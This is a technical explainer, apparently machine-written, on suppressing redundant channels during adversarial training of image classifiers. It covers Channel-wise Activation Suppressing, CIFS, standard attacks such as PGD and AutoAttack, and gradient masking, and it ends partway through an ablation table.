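# Suppressing redundant channels during adversarial training: methods, costs and effect on robustness

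## What are channels, adversarial training and the attacks used to test it?

An attacker who can compute how an image-classifying neural network responds to its input can make it misclassify a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which means training the network on images altered in this way. A small network trained like this still misclassifies more than half of its test images under a strong attack.

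One proposal for improving adversarial training is to damp some of the network's channels, the internal units that each respond to one visual pattern. Attacks seem to activate channels that stay mostly inactive on ordinary images. If those channels add little to correct answers, damping them during training should barely reduce accuracy and should block one route of attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a training method, and later methods address the same problem.

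### Channels and the networks that contain them

A convolution filter is a small grid of learned weights, often three positions high and three wide. The network slides the filter across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and at each position multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. This produces a two-dimensional map, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The network then usually applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

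A layer has many filters and therefore many channels. To compare them, researchers reduce each one to a single number by global average pooling. For a channel $f_k$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the channel-wise activation is

$$\hat f_k = \frac{1}{H \times W}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} f_k(i,j).$$

Pooling discards information. A four-by-four channel with one 8 and fifteen zeros has the same activation, 0.5, as a channel with 0.5 everywhere.

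In the networks discussed here, a final linear layer takes the pooled value $\hat f_k$ of each channel $k$ in the last convolution layer and computes one score per class, the logit $z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\hat f_k$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. While channel $k$ stays at zero, its weight $w_{ck}$ has no effect, however large it is. An attack that raises the channel from zero to 2 adds $2w_{ck}$ to the logit of class $c$.

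Most experiments on channel suppression use ResNet-18, an 18-layer network in four blocks, with shortcut connections that add a layer's input to the output of a later one. Its last block has 512 channels. WideResNet has the same design but more channels per layer. WideResNet-34-10, for example, has 34 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. The test images come from a few public collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures, also 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes. SVHN contains digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers. Tiny ImageNet has pictures of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.

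### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that lies within a fixed distance of an ordinary image $x$ and that the network misclassifies. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, attacks within this limit reduce the accuracy of the one entry with ordinary training from 94.78% on clean test images to 0.0%.

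Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss $\mathcal{L}$ that an altered image $x_i'$ can give the network $f_\theta$ on the true label $y_i$. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. The outer minimization adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower that worst loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it, commonly with ten gradient steps per batch of images. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

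Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, even without channel suppression. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 17.47 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

Two variants of the objective recur throughout the literature. TRADES applies cross-entropy to the clean image only and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's output probabilities $p$ on the clean and on the altered image:

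$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. (Many papers use β for this weight, but here β always means suppression strength.) Increasing the weight can lower clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer, a network that uses attention layers in place of convolutions. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with a weight of 3 and was slightly lower at 6 than at 2.

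MART, the second variant, keeps a classification loss on the altered image and adds a term that penalizes the probability of the most likely wrong class. It also multiplies the KL penalty by $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the true class on the clean image. Images that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence add almost nothing to the penalty, so training focuses on the others.

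### How the attacks work

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and moves each value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the update as

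$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, often 2/255, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the permitted range. PGD-20 means twenty such steps. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit.

Both attacks normally maximise cross-entropy as a proxy for the attacker's real aim, a wrong classification. The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses the margin $\max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y$, the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the true class $y$. The network misclassifies the input when this margin is positive. In this literature, "CW" usually means PGD used to maximise this margin.

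A case with three classes shows how the two losses can part ways. Let the logits be (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), with the first class true, and suppose that the attacker can reach either of two altered images:

| | Logits | Probability of true class | Cross-entropy | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.46 | −1.0 | correct |
| Image A | (2.0, 1.9, 1.9) | 0.36 | 1.03 | −0.1 | correct |
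| Image B | (2.0, 2.1, 0.0) | 0.45 | 0.81 | +0.1 | wrong |

Cross-entropy favours A, because A raises both rivals and takes more probability from the true class, but A fails as an attack. The margin counts only the leading rival, so it favours B, which succeeds. Multiplying the starting logits by 20 leaves the prediction unchanged but shrinks the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the logits to a few billionths, small enough to be lost in rounding errors. The slope of the margin does not change. A defence that merely inflates its logits can therefore look strong against PGD.

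All of these are white-box attacks, which require the network's gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, and can either craft adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they transfer, or query the target repeatedly. The ZOO attack, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) includes in its comparison, slightly changes one pixel value at a time and estimates the gradient from the change in the loss. At two queries per value, a complete estimate for one CIFAR image takes 6,144 queries. NAttack, the query-based attack that Bai and colleagues chose, learns a probability distribution of adversarial perturbations around an image, using a loss similar to the CW margin. They capped it at 20,000 queries.

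AutoAttack combines four attacks and requires no tuning by the user. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, run on cross-entropy; Auto-PGD run on a margin divided by a difference between logits, so that scaling up the logits does not weaken the attack; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class; and Square, a black-box attack that tries random square patches. An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four. In the same paper, a face-recognition network with a privacy defence had 88.8% accuracy under Square, 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under each version of Auto-PGD, and zero under the four combined.

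For an adversarially trained network the attacks usually agree far better than that. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, ran the full range against a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and no suppression:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.04 | 59.26 |
| FGSM | 56.96 | 29.83 |
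| PGD-20 | 49.12 | 25.17 |
| PGD-100 | 47.51 | 24.16 |
| CW | 48.19 | 24.28 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 21.26 |

Accuracy under PGD and CW differs by about one point here, and AutoAttack lowers it by roughly four more. The drop under AutoAttack can be larger. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet trained with a low-compute one-step method scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Many gains in this field are two or three points under PGD, and differences of that size are weak evidence until confirmed with AutoAttack.

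### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence can raise a network's robustness scores without making the network any safer. If the defence makes the gradients available to attackers zero, random or misleading, gradient-based attacks fail even though small changes to an input can still fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation.

One well-known case is the defence k-Winners-Take-All, a form of suppression that keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can change which values are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide even to nearby points. Bai and colleagues measured 50.72% accuracy for this defence under PGD-20, but 16.72% under a 100-step attack that uses averaged gradients and a margin loss. Gonçalves and colleagues cite this defence as their reason for avoiding any hard selection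 of the top channels.

Several signs suggest gradient masking. A one-step attack may lower accuracy more than an iterative one, or a black-box attack more than a white-box one. Accuracy may stay high however far the attacker raises the limit $\varepsilon$. An unusually wide gap between accuracy under PGD and under CW suggests that one of the two losses is giving the attack poor gradient directions. The clearest sign is higher accuracy under attack than on clean images. An attacker can always return the original image, so a competent attack cannot raise accuracy. If accuracy does rise, either the attack has pushed some misclassified images into their correct class, or the two scores come from different models or different images.

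Some checks for gradient masking can run automatically. *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 configurations with known masking, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. A more common check is whether the later attacks in AutoAttack find adversarial examples that Auto-PGD missed. They found no more on the models in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which treats the result as consistent with an absence of masking. That interpretation is fair, but the evidence is weak because none of AutoAttack's four attacks is adapted to the particular defence being tested.

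The designer of an adaptive attack studies the defence and targets the component most likely to fail. If a component has no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients (BPDA). If the defence is random, the attacker can average over many random draws (EOT). *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of defences that clean the input with a diffusion model, and one in which PGD with EOT was the better test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem by generally requiring defences to have non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop when they classify. It also welcomes adaptive attacks on the models it lists. A suppression module can satisfy all three rules and still have a weak point in the step that decides which channels to damp.

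### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often falls while the training loss keeps dropping and clean accuracy holds steady. Huang and colleagues describe this as robust overfitting. A network saved at its peak robust accuracy (the "best" checkpoint) can be clearly more robust than the same network at the end of training (the "last" checkpoint), so results depend on which checkpoint was tested.

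Careful authors report robust accuracy at both the best and the last checkpoint, because a new method can improve either one alone. A method that only slows the decline in robust accuracy will beat the baseline at the last checkpoint but tie with it at the best, and stopping the baseline early would have achieved the same result. Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the test images amounts to tuning the method on the test set. Wu and colleagues describe a widely used recipe that sets aside 1,024 training images and picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them under PGD-40. Even then, selecting by PGD accuracy will favour any checkpoint at which PGD happens to work badly.

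### The best scores so far

The highest AutoAttack score among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench is 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The model is a WideResNet-94-16 with an added operator, MeanSparse, which removes small deviations of internal features from their average. The same network scores 73.71% without it. However, an attack with BPDA lowers the modified network's score to 73.10% on RobustBench, so the apparent gain becomes a small loss. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, using a large vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard.

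These networks are very large and use tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic training images, so the plain ResNet-18's 44.28% is the fairer comparison for most work on channel suppression.

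## Which channels do adversarial examples switch on?

An adversarial example changes the pixels only slightly, but by the last layers the difference has grown large enough to alter the prediction. Bai and colleagues compared activations channel by channel in networks with ordinary training. They found that attacked images produce higher activations than clean ones and spread the activity more evenly, switching on channels that clean images of the same class seldom use. Adversarial training largely removes the difference in activation size, but some of the seldom-used channels still respond to attacked images. Suppression methods target these channels.

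### Magnitude and frequency

Bai and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another adversarially. They then recorded the 512 channel activations in each network's penultimate layer for the clean test images and their PGD-20 versions.

A channel's magnitude is its average activation over the test images, computed separately for clean and attacked images. In the ordinary network, magnitudes are generally higher for attacked images. Adversarial training narrows this gap, mainly by lowering the magnitudes for attacked images. In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues similarly found that histograms of activation size looked alike for clean and attacked images in a ResNet-18 without their module. However, a histogram pools all the channels, so it stays the same if an attack swaps the values of two channels, even though the logits can change completely.

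Bai and colleagues measured activation frequency separately for each channel. They count a channel as active when its activation exceeds 1% of the largest activation among the 512 channels. If the largest is 2.0, the cutoff is 0.02, and a channel at 0.03 counts as much as one at 1.9. They counted how many images of a single class activate each channel (the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class). They then numbered the channels in descending order of this count on clean images and plotted the counts for attacked images in the same order.

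In the ordinary network, attacked images give a flatter curve than clean images. They often activate channels at the far end of the ranking, which clean images rarely activate, and they activate some of the most frequently activated channels less often. In the adversarially trained network, the two curves are much closer, but attacked images still activate some of the rarely activated channels, at about positions 350 to 500. Bai and colleagues call these channels redundant.

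### Checks on other networks, images and thresholds

The increase in magnitude also appears in VGG16, an older convolutional network without shortcut connections, and adversarial training also reduces it there. Many more of VGG16's channels are at zero. Bai and colleagues also find active redundant channels in ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES and MART, this time at about positions 200 to 512.

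The SVHN plot covers one class, the digit 0. Attacked images frequently activate channels 200 to 500 in the ordinary network and 250 to 400 in the adversarially trained one. The second range is narrower but still a sizeable share of the layer.

Adversarial training on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, was too slow for the researchers to run, so they used two existing ResNet-152 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. They attacked 5,900 dog pictures using PGD-30 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. In the normally trained network, the attack again makes the channels' activation frequencies more even. In the adversarially trained network, the frequencies for clean and attacked images are closer, but those for attacked images are still higher. This test is looser than the others because "dog" covers more than a hundred ImageNet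 classes, and a channel that rarely activates for dogs in general may activate often for one breed.

Bai and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 0.5% and 5% on adversarially trained networks. The curves became noisier in places but kept their general shape. They describe the rule inconsistently. In the main text they compare activation values with the largest value, but in the appendix they compare activation counts with the largest count.

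If a relative cutoff is set separately for each image, an attack can also make a channel count as active without changing its value. Suppose the largest activation on a clean image is 2.0. A 1% cutoff is then 0.02, and a channel with the value 0.015 counts as inactive. If an attack lowers the largest activation to 1.2, the cutoff drops to 0.012 and the same channel counts as active. The results with a 5% cutoff make it unlikely that such borderline cases explain the whole pattern. Still, because the cutoff moves, Bai and colleagues advise comparing clean with attacked images only within one network.

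### Ordering channels by their weight for the true class

A rarely used channel is not necessarily harmful. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, therefore ordered the channels by their effect on the prediction. They define the relevance of a channel to a class as the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the channel-wise activation. In the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so the relevance is simply the weight:

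$$\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial \hat f_k} = w_{yk}.$$

A channel is positively relevant to class $y$ if this number is above zero and negatively relevant if it is zero or below. Relevance depends on the class, so the same channel can be positively relevant to "ship" and negatively relevant to "cat".

For each class, Yan and colleagues averaged every channel's activation over all test images of that class and divided the averages by the largest one. They also counted how often each channel was activated, using a 1% cutoff. They then sorted the 512 channels by their weight for the class, from most positive to most negative.

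In the ordinary network, clean images activate the positively relevant channels strongly and often, while PGD-20 images amplify the negatively relevant ones. Adversarial training brings the two profiles closer together by making attacked images activate the positively relevant channels more and the negatively relevant ones less. But around 150 negatively relevant channels, between positions 350 and 512, remain much more active on attacked images than on clean ones, and each of them lowers the score of the true class.

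The two plots order channels differently, so the similarity between these positions and the range that Bai and colleagues found is not a replication. Position 400 is a channel that clean images rarely activate in one plot and a channel with a low weight for the true class in the other. The two groups also trained separate networks, so channel 400 in one does not correspond to channel 400 in the other.

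Negatively relevant channels can be quite active. For the class "airplane" in the adversarially trained network, Yan and colleagues report that channels 300 to 512 activate with frequencies above 0.4 and average magnitudes above a tenth of the largest.

Part of their finding also follows from the logit being a weighted sum. An attack can lower the true class's logit only by lowering the activation of some positively relevant channels or raising that of some negatively relevant ones. Yan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), which includes the same experiments, describes attacks on ordinary networks as doing both. The informative results are how much of this change remains after adversarial training and how widely it is spread across channels.

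### Robust and fragile classes

Without channel suppression, the adversarially trained network in *CIFS* classifies 46.6% of all test images correctly under PGD-20. This robust accuracy varies widely by class: it is 69.0% for "automobile", 25.5% for "deer" and 16.7% for "cat".

Yan and colleagues link the gap to how closely channels' activations track their weights. For "automobile", the channels with the largest weights are usually also the most active. For "cat", the most active channels lie between positions 26 and 125, so the network relies most on channels that favour "cat" only moderately. This comparison gave them the idea of scaling each channel by its relevance, in addition to damping the negatively relevant ones.

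The comparison is suggestive, but it rests mainly on two classes at opposite extremes, with no correlation reported across all ten. A third factor, the resemblance between cats and dogs in 32-by-32-pixel images, could also produce both effects. It could make "cat" easy to attack and lead the network to recognise cats largely through channels that respond to both animals.

### Correlation and cause

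None of these measurements shows that the extra channels cause the errors. Their activity could equally accompany misclassification without causing it.

In the experiment of Yan and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 has 0% accuracy under PGD-20, so it classifies every attacked airplane as a ship, a bird or something else. Clean ships presumably activate some channels that clean airplanes seldom activate. If the attacked airplanes end up in several wrong classes, their activity will spread over the channels of all those classes, and the frequency curve for "airplane" will flatten. Comparing attacked airplanes with clean images of the classes that the network mistakes them for would be a useful control, but neither group reports one.

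Results from fully connected networks, which have no convolution channels, fit this reading. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) tracks their active pathways, the chains of active units from input to output. On small two-class datasets, attacks make the pathways of different classes overlap more. The overlap under attack is smaller in adversarially trained networks. Attacked images thus seem to activate pathways of the other class, though pathways in such small networks are only loosely analogous to channels in ResNet-18.

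The leftover activity after adversarial training is harder to explain this way, because the network still classifies nearly half of the attacked images correctly. But the plots average over correct and incorrect answers, so the misclassified images could account for much of it. Testing whether the suspect channels cause the errors or result from them would require holding those channels at their values for the clean images during an attack and checking whether the network still fails.

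Later authors sometimes describe this evidence more strongly. Gonçalves and colleagues credit both papers with observing that non-robust features, patterns that help on clean images but that small perturbations can corrupt, are often concentrated in specific channels. But both groups measured where activity rises. Yan and colleagues say they can explain only intuitively why adjusting channels would improve robustness.

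### What "redundant" can mean

Bai and colleagues treat channels as redundant when clean images rarely activate them, but also describe these channels as less important for the prediction. Activation frequency alone doesn't show how important a channel is. In the invented example below, the true class is "cat" and the next most likely class is "dog". The last column gives the change in the margin (the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit) when an attack raises the channel's activation by 0.5. A positive change brings the network closer to an error.

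| Channel | Active on clean cats | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | +0.80 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| B | 3% | +0.60 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| C | 70% | +0.02 | +0.90 | +0.44 |
| D | 60% | −0.70 | +0.10 | +0.40 |

Only B is rarely active, only C has a weight for "cat" close to zero, and only D is negatively relevant. Damping rarely active channels would suppress B, which supports the right answer whenever it is active. Damping negatively relevant channels would suppress D but leave C alone, because C's weight for "cat" is slightly positive. Yet raising C does the most damage, because it adds so much to the score for "dog". Selecting channels by their relevance to the true class therefore misses some that an attacker can use.

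Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, call a channel redundant when it duplicates another. They compare the two-dimensional outputs of the active channels by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two channels have the same pattern up to a scaling factor. They group channels with a similarity above 0.95, and a channel is redundant if its group has more than one member. The effective number of active channels is the number of groups, so 512 channels in 400 groups count as 400. A redundant channel in this sense may be active on every image and carry a large positive weight.

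By this measure, adversarially trained networks have more redundant channels than ordinary ones, and the number tends to grow with the size of the perturbations used in training. The pattern holds for several architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Carletti and colleagues also find more channels that are active at 95% or more of their positions on every image in the dataset. They conclude that adversarial training reduces the network's effective capacity, which may partly explain its lower clean accuracy. But they point out that engineers add redundancy to signals to protect them from noise, as in error-correcting codes. Duplicate channels might therefore contribute to robustness, and removing them could do harm.

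*One Bit Matters* (Wang, 2018) proves, within a formal model, that adversarial examples can exist only if a classifier's features are redundant in the information-theoretic sense. The result applies to features in general and provides no rule for choosing which of 512 channels to damp.

The channel may be too coarse a unit. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) reports that attacks change only some of the values within an activation, whereas channel methods scale all of them by the same factor. Channel-wise activations can hide such changes because pooling discards the position of each value. This matters in the earlier layers of ResNet-18, where the next filters respond to a value's position as well as its size, but not in the penultimate layer, where only the averages reach the logits.

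## How does Channel-wise Activation Suppressing work?

Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) attaches a small second classifier to an inner layer and multiplies each channel by that classifier's weight for one class. This damps channels with a small weight for that class, regardless of how often clean images activate them. Bai and colleagues diagnosed the problem by counting how often each channel is active, but CAS doesn't use those counts.

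### The module step by step

The module can follow any inner layer. In the main ResNet-18 experiments it follows the last block. It first pools each channel into its channel-wise activation $\hat f_k$. The auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer, then computes one score per class:

$$u_c = \sum_k M_{ck}\,\hat f_k.$$

$M_{ck}$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$, and the weights for one class form a column $M_c$. Ten classes and 512 channels require 5,120 weights, which is few compared with the roughly 11 million in ResNet-18.

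Next, the module picks one class and multiplies every value in channel $k$ by the weight for that class:

$$\tilde f_k(i,j) = M_{ck}\, f_k(i,j), \qquad c = \begin{cases} y & \text{in training} \\ \arg\max_j u_j & \text{at test time.}\end{cases}$$

During training, the module uses the true label $y$ as the class. At test time there is no label, so it uses the class with the highest auxiliary score. The reweighted channels then go to the next layer, and the network makes its final prediction from them.

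Suppose an invented network has three channels and two classes, with columns $M_{\text{cat}} = (0.9, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $M_{\text{dog}} = (0.1, 0.3, 0.9)$. If a clean picture of a cat gives the activations (1.0, 0.2, 0.1), the auxiliary scores are 0.97 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". The module therefore uses the cat column, which reweights the activations to (0.9, 0.06, 0.01). These add up to 0.97, the cat score, so the later layers receive each channel's contribution to that score.

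In CAS, the channel multipliers depend on the image only through the predicted class. A single module trained on CIFAR-10 has ten possible sets of multipliers, and every image it classifies as a cat gets the same set. Gonçalves and colleagues describe CAS as suppressing channels separately for each image, which is true in this limited sense.

"Suppressing" is also a loose description of the multiplication. The published equations do not confine the weights to the range from 0 to 1, so a weight of 1.5 amplifies a channel and a negative weight reverses its sign. When the module follows the last block of ResNet-18, only pooling and the final linear layer remain, and the logit of class $c$ becomes

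$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,M_{\hat y k}\,\hat f_k,$$

where $\hat y$ is the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts. If $w_{ck}$ and $M_{\hat y k}$ are both negative, activity in channel $k$ raises the score of class $c$.

### The loss contains no penalty on activity

A network can have several modules at different layers. With $S$ of them, the loss for an attacked training image $x'$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p^{\,s}(x'), y\big).$$

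The first term is the usual cross-entropy of the final prediction $p$. The second is β times the average cross-entropy of the auxiliary predictions $\hat p^{\,s}$, each of which is the softmax of one module's scores. Bai and colleagues used two modules with β = 2 on WideResNet-34-10 and three modules with β = 3 on VGG16, so each auxiliary loss had the same weight as the main one.

The parameter β is the weight of a classification loss, although Bai and colleagues describe it as controlling the strength of suppression. No term in the formula measures how large the activations are or how many channels are active. A higher β puts more weight on the auxiliary classifier predicting the correct class, and any effect on suppression is indirect. Setting β to zero in the formula would leave the multiplication in place, but Bai and colleagues use β = 0 to mean ordinary adversarial training without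 the module.

The auxiliary loss can be the same whether the weights suppress channels or amplify them. Adding 1 to every weight in the example changes the cat column to (1.9, 1.3, 1.1) and the dog column to (1.1, 1.3, 1.9). Both scores for the clean cat rise by 1.3, to 2.27 and 1.55. Softmax depends only on the difference between them, which is still 0.72, so the auxiliary prediction and its loss don't change. But every multiplier is now above 1, so the module amplifies all three channels.

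The auxiliary loss determines how a channel's weights differ between classes, but not their overall level. That level depends on the main loss, which also trains $M$ because $M$ multiplies the features, and on weight decay, a mild general penalty on large weights. The weights in $M$ therefore have to serve as both a classifier and a set of multipliers, and weights that classify well may not work well as multipliers.

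Suppression seems to occur in practice. Bai and colleagues plotted activation frequencies for a ResNet-18 trained with CAS and found that all channels are active less often, especially those that clean images seldom activate. They report the same for TRADES, MART and SVHN. They do not say whether they counted activations before or after the multiplication. If they counted afterwards, a channel with a multiplier near or below zero would look inactive regardless of the preceding layers' output.

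Yan and colleagues object that the plots do not show that CAS suppressed the channels it was meant to suppress. They are right, because the CAS network has its own channels, which Bai and colleagues ranked separately, so the plots cannot show what happened to any particular channel in the ordinary adversarially trained network.

### True labels in training, predicted labels at test time

For plain adversarial training with CAS, each batch goes through these steps:

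1. Run PGD on the full loss, including the auxiliary terms, to obtain the attacked images $x'$.
2. Pass $x'$ through the network up to the module, pool the channels and compute the auxiliary cross-entropy.
3. Multiply the channels by the column of the true label.
4. Pass the result through the remaining layers and compute the main cross-entropy.
5. Update the network's weights and $M$ together, using the gradient of the combined loss.

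The published listing puts step 5 after the loop over batches, which would mean one update per epoch, or pass through the data. This is presumably a mistake. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training lasted 200 epochs and used a PGD-10 attack with a step size of 2/255 and a random start.

Step 3 uses the true label's column even when the auxiliary classifier gets the attacked image wrong. The layers after the module therefore never train on channels reweighted for the wrong class, but at test time they have to deal with them. Suppose an attack changes the cat's activations from (1.0, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.7):

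| Image | Activations | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Column used | Reweighted activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | (1.0, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.97 | 0.25 | cat | (0.9, 0.06, 0.01) |
| Attacked cat in training | (0.6, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.78 | cat | (0.54, 0.09, 0.07) |
| Attacked cat at test time | (0.6, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.78 | dog | (0.06, 0.09, 0.63) |

In training, the module cuts the third channel, which carries the evidence for "dog", from 0.7 to 0.07. At test time, the dog score is slightly higher than the cat score, so the module uses the dog column. It keeps most of the third channel and cuts the first, the best evidence for "cat", from 0.6 to 0.06. This turns a narrow lead for "dog", the wrong class, into a tenfold one.

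With these columns, the auxiliary prediction changes exactly when the third activation overtakes the first. If both are close to 0.65, the reweighted values of the first and third channels jump from about (0.59, 0.07) to about (0.07, 0.59) as the attack crosses that point. If the final layer just compares these two channels, it would make the same decisions with or without the module, since both versions change their answer at the same point. The module would make the network more confident on either side of that point, but no harder to fool. A real network can learn different features when trained with CAS, so CAS may still improve robustness, but the example shows that the multiplication alone need not do so.

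Using the true label in training may also make the main task too easy. If the cat column kept only the first channel and the dog column only the third, the final layer could identify the label from which channel was left, without any information from the picture. Real columns are less extreme, but they still pass on information about the label. The final layer could learn to depend on this information and then largely repeat the auxiliary prediction at test time. Bai and colleagues observe that a module near the end of the network learns to make predictions very similar to the final ones, although two classifiers using nearly the same features would often agree anyway.

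Bai and colleagues tested the module separately, with attacks on the auxiliary loss alone. It reached 84.95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 47.99% under PGD-20. These are probably the auxiliary classifier's own predictions. If so, the module uses the wrong column for about 15% of clean images and 52% of attacked ones. The full network has 86.79% clean accuracy, so for at least 1.8% of clean images, its final prediction must be right even though the module uses the wrong column.

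Under attack, the final prediction may recover less often from the auxiliary classifier's mistakes. Yan and colleagues tested a version of their own module that closely resembles CAS and judges channels by the single most likely class. When they used PGD-20 to attack only the auxiliary prediction, the auxiliary and final predictions both had 47.24% accuracy. Attacks that also targeted the final output gave the same accuracy. They conclude that once an attack fools the auxiliary classifier, the final prediction fails too. Their module converts the weights into positive multipliers and acts on two blocks, so the accuracy figure does not carry over directly to CAS, but the failure is the same as in the cat example.

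### The versions for TRADES and MART

For the other training methods, Bai and colleagues apply each method's whole loss a second time, to the auxiliary predictions. If $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the loss of the chosen method, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}_D(p) + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathcal{L}_D(\hat p^{\,s}).$$

With TRADES, the auxiliary part of the loss is therefore

$$\frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p^{\,s}(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p^{\,s}(x)\,\|\,\hat p^{\,s}(x')\big)\Big].$$

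The KL penalty affects which column a module uses, because a module whose predictions stay the same under attack also keeps the same multipliers. In the two-class example, the auxiliary probability of "cat" is 0.67 for the clean image and 0.48 for the attacked one, and the KL divergence is about 0.075. The penalty's weight is βλ/$S$. With one module, β = 2 and λ = 6, it is 12, so raising β also penalizes differences between clean and attacked predictions more heavily.

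The MART version shrinks the KL penalty for images that the auxiliary classifier itself classifies confidently. For the cat, it multiplies the divergence of 0.075 by 0.33, giving about 0.025. In both versions the penalty makes the column less likely to change, but the later layers still train only with the true label's column.

### Removing the multiplication and moving the module

Bai and colleagues ran two ablation experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the first, they kept the auxiliary classifier and its loss but removed the multiplication in both training and testing. In the second, they placed the complete module after different blocks.

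| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no module | 84.27 | 60.46 | 46.50 | 48.97 |
| Block 4, auxiliary loss only | 83.42 | 59.81 | 44.20 | 46.27 |
| Block 4, full module | 86.79 | 61.23 | 48.88 | 53.33 |
| Block 2, full module | 71.89 | 49.69 | 40.26 | 46.46 |
| Block 3, full module | 83.05 | 59.20 | 47.84 | 48.19 |
| Blocks 3 and 4, full modules | 83.77 | 58.32 | 48.27 | 54.62 |

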